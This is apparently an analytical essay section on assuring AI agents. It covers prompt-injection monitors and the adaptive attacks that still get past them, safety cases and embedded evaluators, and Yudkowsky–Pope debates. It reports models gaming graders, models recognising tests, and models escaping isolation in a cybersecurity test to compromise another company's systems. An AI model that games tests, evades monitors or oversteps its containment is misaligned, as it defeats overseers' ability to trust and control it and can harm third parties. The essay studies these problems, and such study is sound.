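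Writing a good policy takes a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues had a language model draft and repeatedly revise Tether's 24 rules, using Lean to confirm that each version kept the seven properties. They also specified the labels and the permitted websites for each task. Tether then blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly interfered with 74 of 1,590 honest runs, or 4.7 percent. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 92 percent of the attacks and wrongly interfered with 9.7 percent of the honest runs. But the team had refined Tether's policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so Tether would probably do worse on unfamiliar work.

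A false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent also makes most alarms false, because real attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contains an attack and the monitor catches it, the monitor will also interfere with about 47 harmless runs, so 47 of every 48 alarms will be false. If it asks the user each time, the user will soon learn to click "yes". Debenedetti and colleagues list this fatigue among CaMeL's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies.

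### Permitted but wrong

One AgentDojo task asks a banking agent to change the user's password if it notices a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of each payment from the model, since a stranger could have written it, but showed the trusted dates and amounts. The model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without examining the description, which it needed to judge the payment. The action complied with the policy because no untrusted data had influenced it, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

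The monitor could establish where the agent's information came from, but not whether the agent had enough of it or drew a sensible conclusion. Jiang and colleagues state this limit for their own system, where trust means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". A summary can go to the right person and still be false. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a misled model could enter a false value that one of their forms allows, such as low severity for an urgent problem.

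For software agents, the gap includes sabotage. If a user lets an agent edit a program, a monitor can confine the agent to the right files but cannot tell a repair from a carefully written flaw. Sistla and colleagues report that 28 percent of the recorded runs in one of their benchmarks and 22 percent in the other require interpreting the content, and they conclude that no formal monitor could handle those runs.

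Neither an agent monitor nor an isolation kernel can determine whether sending a message is wise, but the monitor can enforce a finer rule. It can block a message if the recipient's address came from a stranger's email, while a kernel only checks whether the program is allowed to use the network. Both enforce rules that somebody wrote in advance, and whether an action is wise often depends on details that the author of the rules could not foresee.

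Kairos is designed to narrow this gap by giving unclear cases to a second language model, which compares the proposed action with the user's request. When Hempel and colleagues turned off the second model and refused every unclear action, the agent completed 42.7 percent of AgentDojo tasks. With the second model on, the agent completed 85.1 percent, about as many as an agent with no defence, and 2.7 percent of attacks succeeded. Refusing every unclear action made no measurable difference to the attack rate. The benchmark simulates its tools, so these figures measure the decisions and not the isolation. They also come from an older model. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current models resist its attacks even without a defence.

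The second model cannot approve anything that a rule forbids, which limits the harm it can do. But it has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. When another AI system repeatedly adapted its attacks to Kairos, 8.8 percent succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, such as paying a bill according to the instructions on it. In these tasks, the fact that an instruction comes from the document is no longer a reason to refuse it.

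## What assurance is possible when the network's own judgement must be trusted?

People give AI models many jobs whose results no small checker could confirm. A company may ask a model which research to fund, whether a chemical process is safe to scale up, or why a machine keeps failing. A monitor can control who receives the answer but cannot check whether it is right. A manager who reads the answer first is a safeguard only if they can recognise bad advice. If they approve everything, a single wrong answer from the model can be enough to cause harm, so the model is in the TCB.

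### Limiting dangerous thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would keep minimising even when the component is an intelligent machine. Arbital's *Minimality principle* does this for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. It assumes that every increase in such a system's power adds some danger, and concludes that the builders should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky.

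Searching every field of knowledge for a way to reach a goal is more dangerous than searching one field. In a minimal design, most operations would search a single field. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and validate its results.

This resembles a processor's privileged mode, which reserves dangerous instructions for a few programs. But hardware can recognise a privileged instruction, while nobody has a mechanism that reliably recognises a dangerous kind of thought in a neural network. Much of a model's usefulness for research also comes from wide searches.

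MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, argues that the case for a system's security should rest on as few assumptions as possible. Suppose a programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

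Adding more hidden keys would help much less. If an attacker had to find seven keys and had an independent 50 percent chance of finding each, they would succeed once in 128 attempts. But if there is a 10 percent chance that some flaw exposes the whole disk, the attacker's overall chance is at least 10 percent, however many keys there are.

Yudkowsky applies this to an AGI that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should measure the improvement rather than rely on a guess about how fast it can happen, and they should suspend the system at a set limit until a programmer approves what has happened so far. The system should also use only abilities that an operator has approved, so that safety does not depend on the operator pressing a stop button in time.

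Such rules can remove assumptions about everything around the model's judgement, but not the assumption that the judgement is sound. The hash works because the computer never needs to know the password, whereas someone who asks a model for advice does need the advice. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the builder of a simple internet service can look up established defences, but the builders of a very novel system have to invent their own.

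In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of one agent with long-term goals. This is similar to dividing an operating system into isolated programs. Companies have since built such services, but many of them run on the same general-purpose models. A narrow task limits what one service can do, but services that share a model also share its faults. A person or a model must also judge whether the combined results make sense.

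### Safety cases

AI companies, like vendors of large kernels, rely mostly on tests and expert review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

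Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is testing some of the claims such a case might contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
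- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claims about testing and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record would be weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving signs. Most of these claims are also negative requirements in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, so a test can refute them but never fully establish them.

If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no failures. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

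Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing by outsiders before release may not be enough. A model may recognise that it is being tested. The most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders test the version intended for release. Many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

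### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have therefore gained more access to the companies. In 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described outside groups testing early versions of its models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed whole companies instead of single models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI.

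In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

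The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows that an assessor inside a company can publicly question the company's conclusions.

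The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers of these reports therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, whereas they could recheck a Lean proof on their own computers.

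OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI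 uses only internally, which may pose the most severe risks. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

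Products that passed Orange Book evaluations withstood attacks no better than others, which is a warning for evaluations of neural networks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which is a better target than a list of features. It also recommends that their findings influence the developer's decisions. This would make a safety case much more informative, but its strength would still depend on how well the assessors can search for failures.

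### Is security the wrong comparison?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky was wrong to apply lessons from computer security to AI training. Machine learning often tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. For example, swapping neighbouring layers of some networks causes little loss of performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol may make it useless. Larger models also tend to be more robust, whereas larger programs are usually harder to secure.

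Pope mainly argued that training has no intelligent opponent. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that produces a model with good values 99 percent of the time doesn't face this problem, because the training process will not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepted that users attack models with hostile prompts, and that a model with bad values could itself become an adversary. But he thought developers should concentrate on not creating such a model, which he did not consider an adversarial task. He also didn't think good values require resistance to every possible input, since extreme pain or exhaustion can make decent people behave badly.

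One reader replied that training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to ask what else might score well, even though the search is not hostile. Yudkowsky's dialogue had made a similar point, that any process strongly selecting for an outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Later evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI gives this reply some support. They found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what they believed their grader wanted over what users had asked for, even though nobody had attacked the training.

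If Pope's 99 percent is right and each new model has an independent 1 percent chance of bad values, the chance that at least one of twenty models has them is about 18 percent. That risk might be acceptable for models that write advertisements but not for models that run a country's power stations. Nobody can currently measure the 99 percent, because a model with bad values might pass the same tests as a good one. Pope's argument is a good reason not to assume that training will fail, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular run succeeded.

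*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint, that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu were replying to critics of their own AI work, so they had an interest in the dispute. But their complaint is a reason to examine the analogy with operating systems point by point.

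### Keeping unassured models out of critical roles

When engineers cannot assure a component, they can give it a job in which its failure would do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think no such job exists for the most capable AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, that a safe system may be possible in principle but researchers are not on course to build one in time. He expects the first failure of a really dangerous system to be fatal, which would rule out learning from mistakes.

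In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published a less absolute version. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

OpenAI has since proposed a weaker condition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a partly AI-written summary of the company's post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed capability threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

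For less powerful models, the case for exclusion depends on the alternative. A hospital that rejects an unassured model still relies on doctors, whose brains nobody can verify either. It trusts them because of their training, their record and the chance that a colleague will notice a mistake. If a model misses fewer diagnoses than the doctors do, excluding it will harm patients. But the average error rate is not enough to decide whether to use the model, because its errors may be distributed very differently from people's.

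### Why flawed kernels were tolerable

Most of the world runs on kernels with thousands of faults. People could tolerate these faults largely because engineers could locate and patch the ones they found, most failures did limited damage, and attackers were usually outside the system. Each of these conditions is weaker for a neural network whose judgement people must trust, so the experience with kernels doesn't show that people can live with flawed networks too.

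When someone reports a flaw in sudo, a programmer can find the faulty lines, fix them and explain why the fix works. A network's bad advice may result from millions of parameters acting together. Its developers usually respond with more training, which may change other behaviour and may only hide the fault. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap examined appeared only to hide the fault.

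Developers of a neural network have much weaker evidence that a particular fault is gone than developers of conventional software do, but fixing faults in the two is otherwise less different than it looks. Some kernel flaws depend on how distant parts of the code interact, and Microsoft's repeated fixes to Defender show that a patch can miss the underlying problem. Research on single neurons may make faults in networks easier to locate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also replace it for every customer at once, while many phones wait months for a patch.

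**Limited damage.** Suppose 1,000 doctors each see one patient with the same rare disease, and each doctor has an independent 1 percent chance of missing it. About ten doctors will miss it. If hospitals instead use copies of one model for all 1,000 patients, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model cannot recognise the disease, the expected number of missed diagnoses is also ten. But the model will most likely miss none, and otherwise it will miss all 1,000. Nothing crashes to alert anyone, so the mistake may continue for a long time.

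Copies of Windows fail alike too, as 8.5 million machines did in July 2024, and the world recovered. Copies of a model also don't behave exactly alike in practice, because they receive different information about each patient. Hospitals could get a second opinion from another company's model, but the two models may share mistakes because companies train on much of the same public text. The possible damage depends mostly on the model's role. A model that drafts replies to customers can do only limited harm, and its owner can learn from its failures as Microsoft learned from worms. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to systems able to cause a disaster that leaves no chance to recover. He and Pope disagree mainly about whether current methods will produce such systems.

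A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and it would then be influencing the evidence about itself. A kernel has no aims, so it does not try to hide its faults from testers. The nearest equivalent is a trap door, which a person planted. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

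That incident shows that a model can overstep its limits without an outside attacker. It does not show that the models had hostile goals, since OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computers. Organisations already deal with this problem with their employees. A bank assumes that some employees may steal, so it limits what each can do alone, requires a second signature on large payments and audits the accounts. The same precautions can limit what a model does, but a second signature adds little if it comes from another copy of the same model.
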